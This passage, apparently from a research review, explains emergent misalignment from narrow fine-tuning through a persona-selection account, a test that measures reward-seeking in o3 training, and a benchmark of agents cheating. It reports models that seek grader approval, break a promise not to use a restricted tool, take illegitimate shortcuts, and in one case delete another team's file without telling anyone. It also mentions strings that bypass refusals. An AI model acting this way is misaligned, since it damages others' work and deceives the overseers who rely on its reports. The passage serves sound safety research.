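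Zhang and colleagues also tried to forecast which questions would receive harmful answers. They used the model's internal activations on each question before the narrow fine-tuning to predict the question's alignment score afterwards. The predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in scores, which shows that the earlier model partly determines where misalignment appears. However, the researchers fitted the formula for these predictions to other questions already scored on the fine-tuned model, so they could not have used it to predict the effect before it occurred.

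By November 2026, researchers still disagreed about why fine-tuning on narrow data has such broad effects. Domingues and colleagues describe three kinds of explanation, based on personas, the intention that the data imply, and the training process. They note that supporters of each have used different models, data and training setups, so nobody has yet tested the explanations against one another.

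### Choosing among personas

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of writers and characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt, so we can predict the example's effect by asking what sort of character that is. This is a specific version of the idea that pretraining acts as the prior for fine-tuning.

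In the strictest version, fine-tuning works like Bayes' rule, with the training examples as evidence about who is speaking:

P(persona | example) ∝ P(persona) × P(answer | prompt, persona).

Suppose the Assistant is initially a careful engineer with probability 99% and a saboteur with probability 1%. The engineer writes insecure code without being asked 1% of the time, and the saboteur 50% of the time. One insecure answer reduces the odds in favor of the engineer from 99:1 to about 2:1, and a second makes the saboteur about 25 times as likely as the engineer. If the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, both characters would probably have supplied it, so the odds would hardly change.

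This explains why the educational version of the data had no broad effect. It also explains inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training prompts to request the unwanted behavior. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which the technique reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. But the behavior remained latent, and targeted prompts could bring much of it back.

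The strict version fails as a quantitative theory of emergent misalignment. After thousands of examples, the two-persona calculation would make the saboteur almost certain, yet the original model gave misaligned answers to only 6% of the questions chosen in advance. Adding a third persona, such as a careless programmer who means no harm, could lower the prediction to any level we like. Without independent measurements of the personas and their probabilities, the formula predicts the direction of the change but not its size. Marks and colleagues also consider the strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence.

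Some of the best support comes from measuring and altering models' internal activity. Marks and colleagues report that Wang and co-workers found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger in emergently misaligned versions. It was also active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters. Amplifying the pattern made the model more misaligned, and suppressing it had the opposite effect. This shows that a representation of such characters helps control the behavior and isn't just correlated with it. But the finding doesn't establish that anyone could have predicted that fine-tuning on insecure code would activate this representation.

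Marks and colleagues published their account in 2026, after most of the results it explains, though they credit the general idea to others who had discussed it since 2022. The account still makes testable predictions. If the Assistant is based on characters in the pretraining data, adding stories about well-behaved AI systems should improve its behavior. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which more descriptions of good AI behavior in pretraining led to a better-behaved assistant, and more descriptions of bad behavior led to a worse one. Under this account, it is also better to train a model to decline to reveal confidential instructions than to claim not to know them, since a false answer would suggest a character who lies.

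The persona account explains other findings less easily. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more broad misalignment than the highest-rated ones, as the account would suggest, but the highest-rated answers caused some too, and writing popular chemistry answers doesn't obviously imply a bad character. Fine-tuning may have eroded some of the earlier safety training, which can happen even with harmless data. The effect of response length that Rao and colleagues found is also hard to explain by character alone.

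Marks and colleagues discuss other difficulties, including models that sometimes contradict themselves about simple sums in a way few people would, and meaningless strings of text that can make models comply with requests they normally refuse. They attribute such cases to the underlying model's limited ability to portray the Assistant, just as a novelist's ignorance can lead a character to say something wrong. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the account harder to refute, because almost any odd behavior could count as a poor portrayal.

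In another test, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that promised a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails. The model had to continue the user's text instead of answering as the Assistant. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the post-trained model favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its pretrained version typically gave each outcome about a 50% chance. Post-training had therefore changed how the model continued the user's text. They don't think this settles whether a model has goals apart from those of its personas.

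They expect personas to remain important because they think deep learning has an inductive bias toward reusing existing abilities over building new ones. A model that can already imitate people with goals can meet the demands of post-training by reusing that ability. They compare this with evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for many purposes. But they give no measure of how strong the bias is, and they accept that much longer post-training could weaken it.

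### Pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning raises a question closer to the dispute about scheming, which is whether a model has the intended motive or just does whatever its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test for this without knowing the model's motive in advance.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style and the developer preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured how often each copy used the style. If the first copy used it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favor would be 50 percentage points. Both copies were trained on documents that mentioned both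 styles, so the mention of a style alone cannot explain the gap.

The researchers applied this test to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in favor of the grader generally grew during reinforcement learning, while gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed small. In one test of honesty, the model had promised not to use a restricted tool but needed it to finish the task. What the model had learned about the grader affected whether it kept its promise much more in the late version than in the early one.

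As a check, they tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in scoring. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, so the method responds to a known difference in training.

People who study AI risk had predicted that reinforcement learning might produce models that seek reward, and the trend is consistent with that prediction. But nobody had calculated how large the gap would be or when it would appear. The method also cannot distinguish a schemer from a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake.

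### Differences in cheating between models

Models on the market also differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of 20 models in 25 scenarios, in which an agent can do an ordinary task properly or take an illegitimate shortcut. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating rates in December 2026 ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it. Models from the same developer can also differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

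These figures cannot show which inductive bias leads to cheating, because the models differ in too many other ways. Their developers used different training data and rewards, and a developer that fixed exploitable tests during training would have reinforced cheating less often. Greater capability could reduce or increase cheating, since a stronger model can complete more tasks honestly but can also find more shortcuts. To isolate the effect of the optimizer or the starting weights, researchers would have to train several versions of one model on the same data and rewards, and compare them at equal capability.
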